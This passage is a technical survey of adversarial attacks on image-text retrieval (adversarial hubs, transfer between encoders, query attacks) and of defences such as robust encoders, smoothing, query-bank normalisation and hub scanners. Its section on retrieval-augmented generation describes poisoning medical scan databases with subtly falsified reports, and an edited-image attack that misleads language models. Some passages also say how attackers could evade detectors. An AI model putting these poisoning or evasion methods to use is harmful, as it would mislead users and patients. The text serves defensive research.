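The share of captions whose own photo ranked first fell from 48.4% to 10.9%, but the share whose photo ranked in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%. A single hub takes up only one place in each list of results, so it is more useful to an advertiser than to someone who wants to hide the correct results.

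Aiming at a single query works much less well. When Zhang, Suya and colleagues targeted the most central of the 100 captions instead of the average, the hub ranked first for only 11.8% of queries. A combined target therefore helps far more in image-text retrieval than it did in hashing.

The average caption embedding is a good target because it is more similar to the captions than they typically are to one another. If many unit vectors have an average similarity of s to one another, their mean has a length of about √s, which is also its average similarity to them. Random pairs of captions in ImageBind have an average similarity of 0.219, so the mean embedding should have an average similarity to the captions of about √0.219 = 0.47. The measured value was 0.454, roughly twice the average similarity between two captions.

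A hundred queries were enough to find this centre, and using more hardly improved the results. Raising the perturbation budget from 8 to 64 levels made more difference, increasing the share of captions for which the hub ranked first from 62.8% to 91.5%.

The attacker needs queries that resemble the real ones. When Zhang, Suya and colleagues attacked COCO searches using captions from a video collection, the success rate fell to 35.8%. It was 10.6% with descriptions of sounds and 4.8% with bird captions.

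### The modality gap

In a joint embedding, pictures tend to lie near other pictures and texts near other texts, with a gap between the two groups. This modality gap survives training because training only requires a picture to be closer to its own caption than to other captions, so the picture can still be closer to other pictures than to its caption. The table gives average cosine similarities in ImageBind.

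| | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Random picture and random text | 0.014 |
| Two random texts | 0.219 |
| Two random pictures | 0.292 |
| Picture and its correct caption | 0.311 |
| Adversarial hub and text queries | 0.392 |
| Centre of the text queries and the queries | 0.454 |

A correct picture scores only 0.311 with its caption because of the gap between image and text embeddings. PGD can move an altered picture much of the way across this gap, to a region where ordinary pictures don't lie. There it scores 0.392 with the average caption, although it is unrelated to most of them. It doesn't have to match any caption well, because genuine pictures don't match their own captions well either.

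This also makes a similarity threshold useless against hubs. A threshold low enough to accept a typical correct picture, with a similarity of 0.311, would also accept the hub. In hashing, by contrast, the 5-bit threshold blocked most targeted attacks.

When the query is a picture, it lies on the same side of the gap as the correct results, so the hub loses this advantage. Zhang, Suya and colleagues tested this on CUB-200, using one photo of each of the 200 bird species as the gallery and 5,724 other photos as queries. The next table gives the percentage of queries for which the hub appeared in the results. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, used here with either a vision transformer (ViT) or a 50-layer convolutional network (RN50) as its image encoder.

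| | Correct photo first, no hub | Hub first | Hub in top 5 | Hub in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 59.5 | 4.1 | 61.0 | 90.7 |
| ImageBind | 59.2 | 5.5 | 62.2 | 87.7 |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 59.4 | 77.7 |

With OpenCLIP-ViT, the hub ranks first for only 4.1% of image queries, compared with 84.4% of text queries on COCO. A photo of the right species is usually closer to the query than the centre of all the bird photos. OpenCLIP-RN50 is worse at telling the species apart, so the hub has more chances to rank first.

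The 90.7% for the top ten is less alarming than it looks because the gallery has only 200 items. Ten places are 5% of it, equivalent to the first 250 places in a gallery of 5,000. The hub was also not far ahead of natural ones. With OpenCLIP-ViT, it ranked first only 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural hub, compared with 207 times as often in the COCO test.

This fits the difficulty Zhou and colleagues had in promoting one product for ten random image queries. Captions also differ, but a hub that crosses the gap between image and text embeddings gets closer to all of them at once.

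### Hubs for chosen subjects

A picture that appears in every search is easy to notice, and an advertiser would rather reach people who search for cars than everyone. Zhang, Suya and colleagues made a hub for one subject by averaging only the captions about it. They tried using captions that contain a given word, and also clusters of captions with similar vectors, such as one about outdoor adventures.

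The hubs for single words ranked first for 28.6% of the captions containing their word and for only 0.2% of captions in general. The cluster hubs ranked first for 100% of the captions in their cluster, but also for 8.6% of all captions. This was over 2,000 captions, far more than for any natural hub, which made the cluster hubs easier to notice.

The 100% figure is probably too high, because the test seems to use the same captions to compute the target and to score the hub. A fairer test computed the target by averaging captions from other collections. The table gives the percentage of COCO captions on the chosen subject for which the hub ranked first. The last column repeats the results for hubs aimed at all captions.

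| Source of the attacker's captions | Hub for a word | Hub for a cluster | Hub for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 67.1 | 91.1 | 35.8 |
| Sounds | 58.9 | 96.7 | 10.6 |
| Birds | 18.2 | 71.6 | 4.8 |

An attacker who has to guess how people phrase their searches can target one subject more easily than all of them. The attacker still had some help in the cluster results, because the clusters came from grouping the COCO captions together with the attacker's, and a real attacker wouldn't have the users' searches to group.

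With a joint embedding, an attacker can target almost any subject by writing a few dozen sentences about it and averaging their embeddings. An attacker on a hashing system could target only subjects with suitable reference pictures, and succeeded less often on categories the network had not learned.

### Transfer between encoders

These results assume that the attacker has the engine's encoders. To test attacks without that access, Zhang, Suya and colleagues made hubs using three models together and tried them on a fourth. They also tested an attack that relies only on queries. The table gives the percentage of COCO captions for which the hub ranked first. AudioCLIP is a version of CLIP that also handles sound.

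| Model attacked | Full access | Transfer from the other three | 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1 | 76.9 | 0.7 |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 84.4 | 76.2 | 0.7 |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0 | 0.2 | 4.6 |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 97.6 | 0.1 | 5.0 |

The two high transfer rates come from closely related models. ImageBind keeps the core image encoder of OpenCLIP-ViT, so an attacker with access to one nearly has access to the other. On the two dissimilar models, the hub ranked first for at most 0.2% of captions. Its typical rank was about 680 out of 5,000 instead of 2,500, which is better but still too low to be useful to an advertiser.

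Targeted attacks therefore still transfer badly between networks that are really different. But attackers now face such networks less often, because many engines build on a few public encoders, whereas older retrieval networks were usually trained separately for each collection. An attacker who guesses the right encoder family may need no access to the engine.

Attacks that only have to spoil the results transfer better, as they did between older networks. *HQA-VLAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) alters the picture by up to 2 levels per pixel and changes one word of the caption. The attack succeeds if the correct picture no longer ranks first. The next table compares its success rate, in percent, with those of simpler attacks that change only the picture or only the word, for text queries on Flickr30K, a set of captioned photos. ALBEF and TCL share a design that, unlike CLIP's, also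 merges picture and text features in a further network.

| Made on → tested on | Picture only (PGD) | One word only | HQA-VLAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT → CLIP-CNN | 8 | 37 | 77 |
| ALBEF → TCL | 7 | 28 | 78 |
| ALBEF → CLIP-ViT | 13 | 43 | 62 |
| CLIP-ViT → ALBEF | 5 | 23 | 42 |

Much of the success comes from the changed word. Replacing a single word does more damage on an unseen model than plain PGD on the image, although a perturbation budget of only 2 levels limits what PGD can do. The set-up also lets the attacker control both the query and the gallery, which an outsider can rarely do. These success rates are therefore better evidence of how sensitive the models are than of the danger to a real search engine.

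Liu, Xu and colleagues attribute part of their improvement to pulling the picture towards wrong captions as well as pushing it away from the right ones. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction*, use the same idea, but update the picture and the text in turn and optimise over randomly cropped copies of the picture. They too report better transfer than earlier methods. Pulling towards wrong items carries over directly from attacks on hashing, since it was already part of the 2019 attack on cross-modal hashing and the pharos-guided attack on image hashing.

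### Why 100,000 requests achieve so little

QAIR removed the original results on Bing with an average of 33 requests, while the hub attack used up to 100,000 requests and ranked first for at most 5% of captions. QAIR's task is easier because it only has to move a query out of its neighbourhood, while a hub has to reach one small region near the centre of the captions. QAIR also used a surrogate network to choose the direction of its changes, whereas the hub attack changed parts of the picture at random and kept the changes that helped.

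Query-based targeted attacks also failed on hashing, partly for lack of feedback. Here the hub attacker learns the exact similarity to the target after every query, but random search still doesn't find a suitable image in 100,000 tries. Such images exist within the budget, because PGD finds them with the same 16 levels.

The attack would be even harder in practice. It needs access to the embedding model, which some companies sell as a service, and an ordinary results page shows much less. JD allowed 500 requests a day, so 100,000 requests would take 200 days. An attacker could start with a hub made on surrogate models and use requests only to refine it, but Zhang, Suya and colleagues leave that to future work.

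In *From Clouds to Hallucinations*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) show the difference between the two goals on a single set of pictures. They add computed clouds and haze to aerial photos used as queries for written descriptions, with the aim of making the engine return descriptions of the weather. They attacked five CLIP-style models with 700 photos and had access to the encoders while computing the clouds.

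The clouds changed the top five results for 98% to 99.7% of the photos, and ordinary blurring changed them for more than 99%. With the clouds, weather descriptions reached the top five for 9% to 43% of the photos, depending on the model, compared with less than 2% after blurring. Counting changed results is therefore almost useless for evaluating an attack unless the test includes a harmless edit for comparison, which the QAIR test on Bing lacked.

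### The Pinecone test

Zhang, Suya and colleagues also attacked an image search application that uses a private variant of CLIP and comes from Pinecone, a vector database company. They made hubs using the public OpenCLIP-ViT model and added them to a gallery of bird photos. A hub ranked first for 7.5% of image queries and in the top five for 31.7%.

A random picture in a gallery of 200 would be in the top five for about 2.5% of queries, so the attack clearly transferred to a model the attacker had never seen. The result is weaker evidence about commercial search engines, because the application is an example that Pinecone publishes for developers, not a customer's shop. The gallery was also as small as in the other bird tests, and the private model is probably similar to the public one.

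The hub came first more often on Pinecone's model than on OpenCLIP-ViT, where the attacker had full access and the rate was 4.1%. This is probably because Pinecone's model is worse at recognising birds. It ranked a correct photo first for only 25.4% of queries, compared with 59.5% for OpenCLIP-ViT. The attack lowered Pinecone's rate only to 24.5%.

The test also used image queries, which resist hubs best. Text queries to the same application might have been much easier to attack, but Zhang, Suya and colleagues did not report testing them.

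### When a language model reads the results

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers a question using items that a search engine finds. A person searching for a lamp will ignore a toaster in the results, but a language model may treat a planted item as evidence. The attacker has to get the item into the results and make the model rely on it.

*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a system that takes a scan, finds similar scans and gives their reports to a language model. The attacker perturbs scans so that the system retrieves them, and rewrites the attached reports to mislead the model. The false reports stay plausible because the model might reject an obvious error. For example, the attacker changes a "massive" finding to "moderate" or replaces viral pneumonia with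 pulmonary oedema.

The attacker doesn't know which scans doctors will submit, so the method groups a sample of the database into 40 clusters and aims one altered scan at the centre of each. This extends the anchor code to handle pictures that form several separate groups, where the original is weak. Each pixel changes by at most 16 levels, and the altered scans make up less than 1% of the database. With CLIP as the search model, GPT-4o's accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from about 90% to 78% on one collection of chest X-rays, but only from 38% to 37% on another.

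An attacker can also edit what a picture shows instead of adding a perturbation, as Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) do in *Vis-Poison*. For a question about how many toes a rooster has, they change the feet in an ordinary photo of a rooster. A language model that can read images plans the edit, an image editor carries it out, and the language model then checks that the picture supports the wrong answer. The search engine still finds the picture because it shows a rooster.

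Researchers added 1,260 edited pictures, one at a time, to galleries of up to 30,000 photos. In the largest gallery of COCO photos, the edited picture ranked first for its target question in 67% of cases with CLIP, 77% with the similar model SigLIP, and 84% with a newer Qwen embedding model. Across all tests with 30,000 photos, the language model gave the attacker's answer in 40% to 65% of cases. When a model could answer correctly without any picture, the edited picture still changed its answer 62% of the time.

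This attack avoids the transfer problem because it doesn't rely on any network encoding the picture incorrectly. A better search model helps the attacker, since it finds pictures on the right subject more reliably. The perturbation budget is not a meaningful limit here, because the change can be large and visible as long as it looks natural.

However, each edited picture works for only one question, whereas a hub can appear in thousands of searches. The galleries also consisted of everyday photos mostly unrelated to the questions. A real database might contain the genuine photo of the rooster, which would be about as close to the question as the edited copy. Liang and colleagues did not measure how often the edited copy would rank above the genuine photo.

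## Which defences carry over to joint image-text retrieval

When people search with words, the altered images are in the gallery, so the engine has no altered query to inspect. Its owner can train the image encoder to respond less to small changes, process each picture before encoding it, or look for hubs, which are pictures that turn up in too many searches. Training clearly helps against small perturbations. Processing makes ordinary searches less accurate, and attackers who expect it can get around much of it. Checks for hubs stop those designed to appear in every search but can miss those aimed at searches on one subject. Several other defences have published results only for classification.

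### Text as a fixed target

Adversarial training of image-only engines could collapse because every descriptor in the loss came from the network being trained. With a model like CLIP, the owner can freeze the text encoder and train the image encoder towards fixed text vectors.

TeCoA, a method from 2023, does this with ImageNet labels. If r(x) is the unit vector of a picture and s_j the unit vector of the phrase for label j, the model gives that label the probability

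p_j = exp(r(x)·s_j / τ) / Σ exp(r(x)·s_k / τ),

where τ is a constant and the sum runs over all labels. PGD alters the picture to lower the probability of its correct label, and training raises it again. Collapse no longer pays, because a single vector for all pictures can't match 1,000 different labels.

FARE, from 2024, needs no text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original image encoder, r₀, and minimises

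‖r(x′) − r₀(x)‖²,

where PGD chooses the altered picture x′ to make this distance as large as possible. This is the normalised form in which Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, analyse FARE and similar methods.

Lowering the distance between unit vectors raises their inner product, and CgAT did nearly the same for hashing by raising the inner product with the centre code. The embedding-shifted triplet (EST) defence used almost the same attack as FARE but trained on a triplet loss instead of moving the image's embedding back.

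| | The attack moves the picture away from | Training moves it towards |
|---|---|---|
| EST | its own current descriptor | a matching picture, and away from a wrong one |
| CgAT | its centre code | the same centre code |
| TeCoA | the text of its label | the same text |
| FARE | its own original descriptor | the same descriptor |

In EST, both images that guide training also change. CgAT's target changes slowly as the codes change, and the targets of TeCoA and FARE stay fixed.

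FARE penalises movement of an image's vector equally in every direction, but only some of that movement affects a text search. If the vector moves by Δ, its similarity to a text s changes by s·Δ, which is zero when Δ is at right angles to s. TRAG, a method by Cui and colleagues, therefore penalises some directions more than others. It calculates how small changes to the text encoder's input would move its output for each of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, then penalises the image's drift most in those directions, giving the most weight to the names that best fit the image. This probably helps less when the query is an image, because those searches also depend on directions that no text uses.

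Three other successors change the training data or the target. QT-AFT adds detailed captions to FARE's approach. AGFT replaces the single correct label with the original model's probabilities for all labels. AdvFLYP, which Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, trains on a million captioned pictures from the web. It perturbs all the pictures in a batch together, so each picture's loss depends on the others. Panum and colleagues had ruled out doing this for a whole training set because it would take too much computation.

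### Recall with robust encoders

Cui and colleagues trained all of these methods on CC3M, a large set of captioned web pictures, and tested them on retrieval. The table gives Recall@1 in percent for one size of CLIP (ViT-B/16), with an attack budget of 2 brightness levels. For text queries, the attack alters the pictures in the gallery.

| | Flickr30K, text query, clean | Attacked | COCO, text query, clean | Attacked | COCO, picture query, clean | Attacked |
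|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.1 | 0.2 | 33.3 | 0.0 | 53.2 | 0.1 |
| TeCoA | 56.0 | 34.4 | 28.0 | 15.1 | 41.3 | 21.9 |
| FARE | 61.6 | 39.3 | 31.3 | 17.4 | 45.0 | 25.7 |
| QT-AFT | 64.5 | 44.8 | 34.3 | 20.2 | 46.1 | 28.1 |
| AGFT | 60.7 | 43.0 | 31.3 | 19.2 | 45.8 | 29.8 |
| AdvFLYP | 60.4 | 42.9 | 31.5 | 19.2 | 44.6 | 27.4 |
| TRAG | 65.8 | 46.7 | 35.8 | 21.6 | 49.2 | 31.0 |

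The original model has almost no recall under attack, while TRAG keeps 60% to 71% of its clean recall. Results are similar for SigLIP, where TRAG raised recall under attack for COCO text queries from 0.2 to 26.9 but lowered clean recall from 46.3 to 43.4.

QT-AFT and TRAG beat the original CLIP on clean text queries, but they also had extra training on CC3M, which may have offset any harm from the defence. The table has no model with that extra training but no perturbed pictures, so the two effects can't be separated. With picture queries, every defended model lost recall.

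Training a small CLIP model with TRAG also took only about four hours on two consumer graphics cards, although *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* had raised doubts about whether adversarial training would scale to the large models that real engines use. After training, the owner would have to encode the whole gallery again.

The main weakness of this evidence is the small attack budget of two levels, an eighth of what the hub attack used. On classification, Cui and colleagues raised the training and testing budgets together, and TRAG's average accuracy under attack fell from 44% at 1 level to 22% at 4. They tested retrieval only with PGD but used stronger attacks for classification, so the reported recall under attack may be too high. Recall measures whether correct results are still retrieved, not whether one planted picture can reach the top of thousands of searches. A robust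 encoder should make hubs harder to build, but these results don't show how much harder.

These methods also leave the text encoder unchanged. On Flickr30K, the average of TRAG's Recall@1 and Recall@10 for text queries was 79 without an attack, 64 when PGD altered the images, and 43 when an attack changed the words. Some of the word changes may have altered the query's meaning, in which case a different result would be reasonable.

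*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) makes the text encoder robust too. On COCO, its models held up well when an attacker changed one or two characters of the query to pull it towards an unrelated text, and lost little accuracy on clean queries. Someone might change a character to get past a filter that uses CLIP to find forbidden pictures, though few people would sabotage their own search. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2024) covers attacks that change the picture and the caption together, and its method did better than TeCoA on COCO.

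### Robust cross-modal hashing

Adversarial training also works for engines that hash both pictures and texts. DSARH, which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues present in *Deep Supervised Adversarial Robust Hashing for Retrieval*, alters each training picture to disturb its code's similarity to the codes of texts and of other pictures. It then trains on the clean and altered pictures together. Unlike CgAT, it uses the pairs directly instead of first combining them into a centre code.

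The next table gives mAP in percent on COCO for 32-bit codes, before and after an attack on the pictures.

| | Picture query | Text query |
|---|---|---|
| DCMH | 61.7 → 45.1 | 61.7 → 34.2 |
| SSAH | 72.3 → 42.2 | 72.8 → 23.1 |
| DSARH | 74.3 → 64.5 | 75.2 → 62.3 |

DSARH lost 10 to 13 points under attack and had the best clean scores of the three. A moderate amount of adversarial training also seems to improve ordinary cross-modal search. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues added adversarial images to the loss, mAP rose at first, then fell again when those images dominated the loss. They suggest that robust image features are easier to match with text.

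DSARH was less successful when it compared only images. On NUS-WIDE with 32-bit codes, it scored 65 on clean queries, while the best undefended method scored 86, though DSARH led 47 to 27 under attack.

The attack in these tests closely resembles the one DSARH trains against, so a different attack might do more damage. DSARH also represents each text as a fixed list of numbers and relies on category labels, so a search engine that accepts free-form sentences couldn't use it unchanged.

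### Smoothing when the query is text

RetrievalGuard averages an image's descriptor over noisy copies of the image, which limits how far a small change to the image can move the descriptor. This limit depends only on the image encoder, so it also holds when the query is a phrase. Gaussian noise can't be added to the words of the phrase, so the method doesn't protect them, but an outsider usually can't alter them.

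What changes is the picture that needs the guarantee. In RetrievalGuard the attacker alters the query, and here the attacker alters a stored picture. Take ImageBind's average similarities and suppose that smoothing leaves them unchanged. A correct photo scores 0.311 with its caption and a random advert scores 0.014, so the advert has to gain 0.297. Its similarity to the caption can't rise by more than its descriptor moves. With noise of σ = 0.1 and RetrievalGuard's bound, the advert stays below the photo as long as the perturbation's length is under

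2σ Φ⁻¹(1/2 + 0.297/4) ≈ 0.037.

A change of 16 levels to every colour value of a 224 × 224 picture has a length of 24, about 650 times as much. The certificate would therefore not cover a hub.

Xia and colleagues have a certificate for encoders such as CLIP's. Let c be the average cosine similarity between the descriptors of the noisy copies and that of the clean picture, and let S = (1 + c)/2. If an attacker changes the picture by at most ε in length, the smoothed descriptor keeps a similarity to the clean one of at least

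2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1.

This equals c when there is no perturbation, and it falls as ε grows. If c = 0.8 and σ = 0.1, the similarity stays above 0.5 for perturbations of length up to 0.061.

This certificate has been extended to image-text retrieval, but the modality gap makes a useful guarantee hard to reach. A certified cosine similarity of 0.5 between the original and attacked descriptors allows the descriptor to turn by 60 degrees. In ImageBind, an image is on average 72 degrees from its own caption and 89 degrees from a random text, so a turn of 9 degrees in the worst direction could rank the random text above the caption. Ruling that out from the angle alone would require a certified similarity of about 0.99.

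Sampling would take longer with a large encoder, but for text searches the engine would do it once, while indexing, and each search would still be instant. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, report about 9 milliseconds per picture for a method that encodes each picture with CLIP on one graphics card. At that speed, the 100,000 noisy copies that RetrievalGuard used would take 15 minutes per picture, or 53 days for the 5,000 photos in the COCO test and 29 years for a million. A user who searched with a picture would have to wait 15 minutes while the engine sampled the query. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) reduces the computation needed for CLIP classifiers.

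Smoothing may still help beyond its provable guarantees. In *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), it raised CLIP's average classification accuracy under attack from 4.0% to 24.7% for perturbations of length 0.5. These perturbations are still small, a third of the length of a one-level change to every colour value.

### Processing pictures before encoding them

*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* tested common changes to gallery images, including JPEG compression, blurring, flips, and colour and perspective shifts. These changes lowered clean Recall@1 on COCO by an average of 14.1% across the models.

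The attacker can apply the same changes to the picture while computing the hub, much as Tolias and colleagues optimised over several resolutions. A hub made this way still ranked first for 24.6% of captions with ImageBind, compared with 85.1% for an undefended engine. The processing therefore had an effect, but 24.6% is still over 6,000 captions, 60 times as many as the strongest natural hub reached, and the adaptation took little effort. The processing also has a drawback for all searches, including the vast majority that no one attacks. The 14.1% loss is for all the changes together, so a single mild one, such as light compression, might cause a much smaller loss and also protect less.

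Blurring and compression mainly remove fine detail, which attackers can avoid relying on. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency Domain Adversarial Attacks on Deep Cross-Modal Hashing*, concentrate their perturbation on an image's coarse patterns because they found that hashing models mostly encode broad shapes and dominant colours. They wanted the attack to transfer better between models, but such a perturbation would probably also survive filtering better.

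### Correcting scores with a bank of queries

Researchers had already developed remedies for natural hubs, and query-bank normalisation is one that suits large engines. It works as follows:

1. The engine collects a bank of typical queries and notes which pictures appear among the top results for at least one of them.
2. For each gallery picture, it stores the similarities p₁ to p_K to the K bank queries that fit the picture best.
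3. When a user's first result is one of the noted pictures, the engine replaces each similarity a with exp(βa) / Σ exp(βp_k), where β sets the strength of the correction.

A picture's similarity to the user's query therefore has to be high relative to that picture's stored similarities. The following invented example uses β = 20 and one stored similarity per picture.

| | Similarity to the user's query | Best similarity in the bank | Corrected score |
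|---|---|---|---|
| Hub for everything | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Correct photo | 0.31 | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| Hub for mountain sports, when the query is about climbing | 0.60 | 0.30 | 403 |

The general hub scores higher than the photo on raw similarity but lower after the correction, because it matches many bank queries even better than this one. The mountain hub gains from the correction because the example bank has no queries on its subject. If that hub didn't rank near the top for any bank query, the engine wouldn't correct its score.

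The measured results on COCO with ImageBind follow this pattern. The table gives the percentage of captions for which the hub ranked first.

| | No correction | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Hub for everything, all captions | 85.1 | 0.0 |
| Hub for a word, captions with that word | 28.6 | 22.9 |
| Hub for a cluster, captions in that cluster | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| Hub for a cluster, all captions | 8.6 | 0.1 |

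*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* gives the same explanation, that the queries a subject hub targets differ from the typical queries in the bank. The last row also shows that the correction removes a cluster hub from nearly all unrelated searches but leaves it in the searches the attacker targets. This side effect is unwelcome because the hub's presence in unrelated searches might otherwise reveal it.

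The correction works well against general hubs and also helps ordinary searches. It raised the share of captions whose own photo ranked first from 48.4% to 49.9% without a hub, and from 10.9% to 49.7% with one. The hub still reached the top ten for 12.2% of captions, even though its makers had not tried to evade the correction.

These results also assume that the engine updates its stored similarities whenever anyone adds a picture. An engine that updates them once a night leaves each new hub uncorrected until the next update. A version that uses only part of the bank runs over 100 times faster, but it let the hub rank first for 3.3% of captions and reach the top ten for 45.2%. A larger bank might catch more subject hubs, but it could need millions of queries to cover what people search for.

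### Scanning the gallery for hubs

The owner can also scan the gallery beforehand and have someone check suspicious items, instead of correcting scores during a search. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool for this. The tool sends thousands of queries to the engine and counts how often each item appears in the top 20, giving more weight to higher positions. It then measures how far each count lies above the median in units of the median absolute deviation, because a few extreme hubs would inflate the standard deviation.

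A second check groups the queries by subject and measures how evenly an item's appearances are spread across the groups. An item that turns up equally for food, cars and weddings scores near 1. The general hubs scored 0.92, and hubs aimed at one subject scored 0.06. Two other checks look for near-duplicates and for items that keep appearing when the queries change slightly.

In the main tests, ten general hubs were hidden among about 5,000 COCO pictures and, separately, 5,000 pictures of food. In both, nine hubs were among the ten most suspicious items, and all ten were in the top 20.

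Subject hubs were again hard to detect. Habler and colleagues put ten of them in a gallery with 15 harmless items that appeared in searches of all kinds. The scan's ten most suspicious items were all harmless ones, so no subject hub made the top ten. When the scan used only queries from the target subject, it found all ten hubs. This beat query-bank normalisation, but the owner has to guess which subjects an attacker might choose, or scan them all.

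False alarms look manageable. Among a million ordinary text passages from web searches, 99.9% scored below 5 and none scored above 10, while planted hubs in the smaller tests scored 13 to 17. These scores come from different collections, so a safe threshold for a picture gallery might differ.

Real attacks may be harder to detect than the hubs in these tests, for two reasons. First, an optimiser could place the test hubs anywhere in the embedding space, whereas an attacker must alter a real picture within a perturbation budget. The resulting hub would probably be less extreme and score lower. Second, the scan took its queries from the gallery's items and their cluster centres. In a joint embedding, pictures lie apart from texts, so a hub aimed at captions might rarely appear in the results when the scan searches with pictures. The gallery's owner could use real text queries instead. The tool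 has a separate check for items retrieved mostly by queries of the other modality, but the published tests include no results for it.

Habler and colleagues did not test attackers who know about the scanner. Such attackers could evade it by making each hub appear in fewer searches. Ten hubs that each appear in 1% of searches would reach as many people as one that appears in 10%, and each would stand out less.

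### Defences without a retrieval test

Xiao and colleagues used three tests to detect altered queries, and only the blur test could carry over to joint image-text retrieval. Its published results cover only hashing engines. The quantisation test needs hash codes, and a hub would pass the distance test because it lies so close to the captions.

Krakover and colleagues use CLIP to compare each picture with ten phrases such as "An image with noise" and flag unusual combinations of similarities. The method needs only 200 clean pictures for setup, and it detected attacks on four image classifiers well. Those attacks did not target CLIP itself. An attacker targeting a search engine built on CLIP already computes the picture's CLIP vector and could add the ten phrases to the loss to evade detection. A detector based on a different model would probably be safer.

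*Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) adds a second perturbation to each incoming picture to counteract the attacker's. On a set of flower photos, this raised CLIP's accuracy under a 4-level attack from 0% to 28% and lowered clean accuracy by one point. The results cover 16 classification datasets. A search engine could do the same to each gallery picture, but the counterattack might not move a hub back to the part of the space where ordinary pictures lie.

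None of these defences addresses pictures whose visible content is false, such as the rooster with altered feet from Liang and colleagues. Such a picture has no perturbation to remove and isn't a hub, and a more robust encoder would still retrieve it. The owner would have to check whether the picture is accurate, for example by comparing it with other pictures of the same subject or tracing its source.
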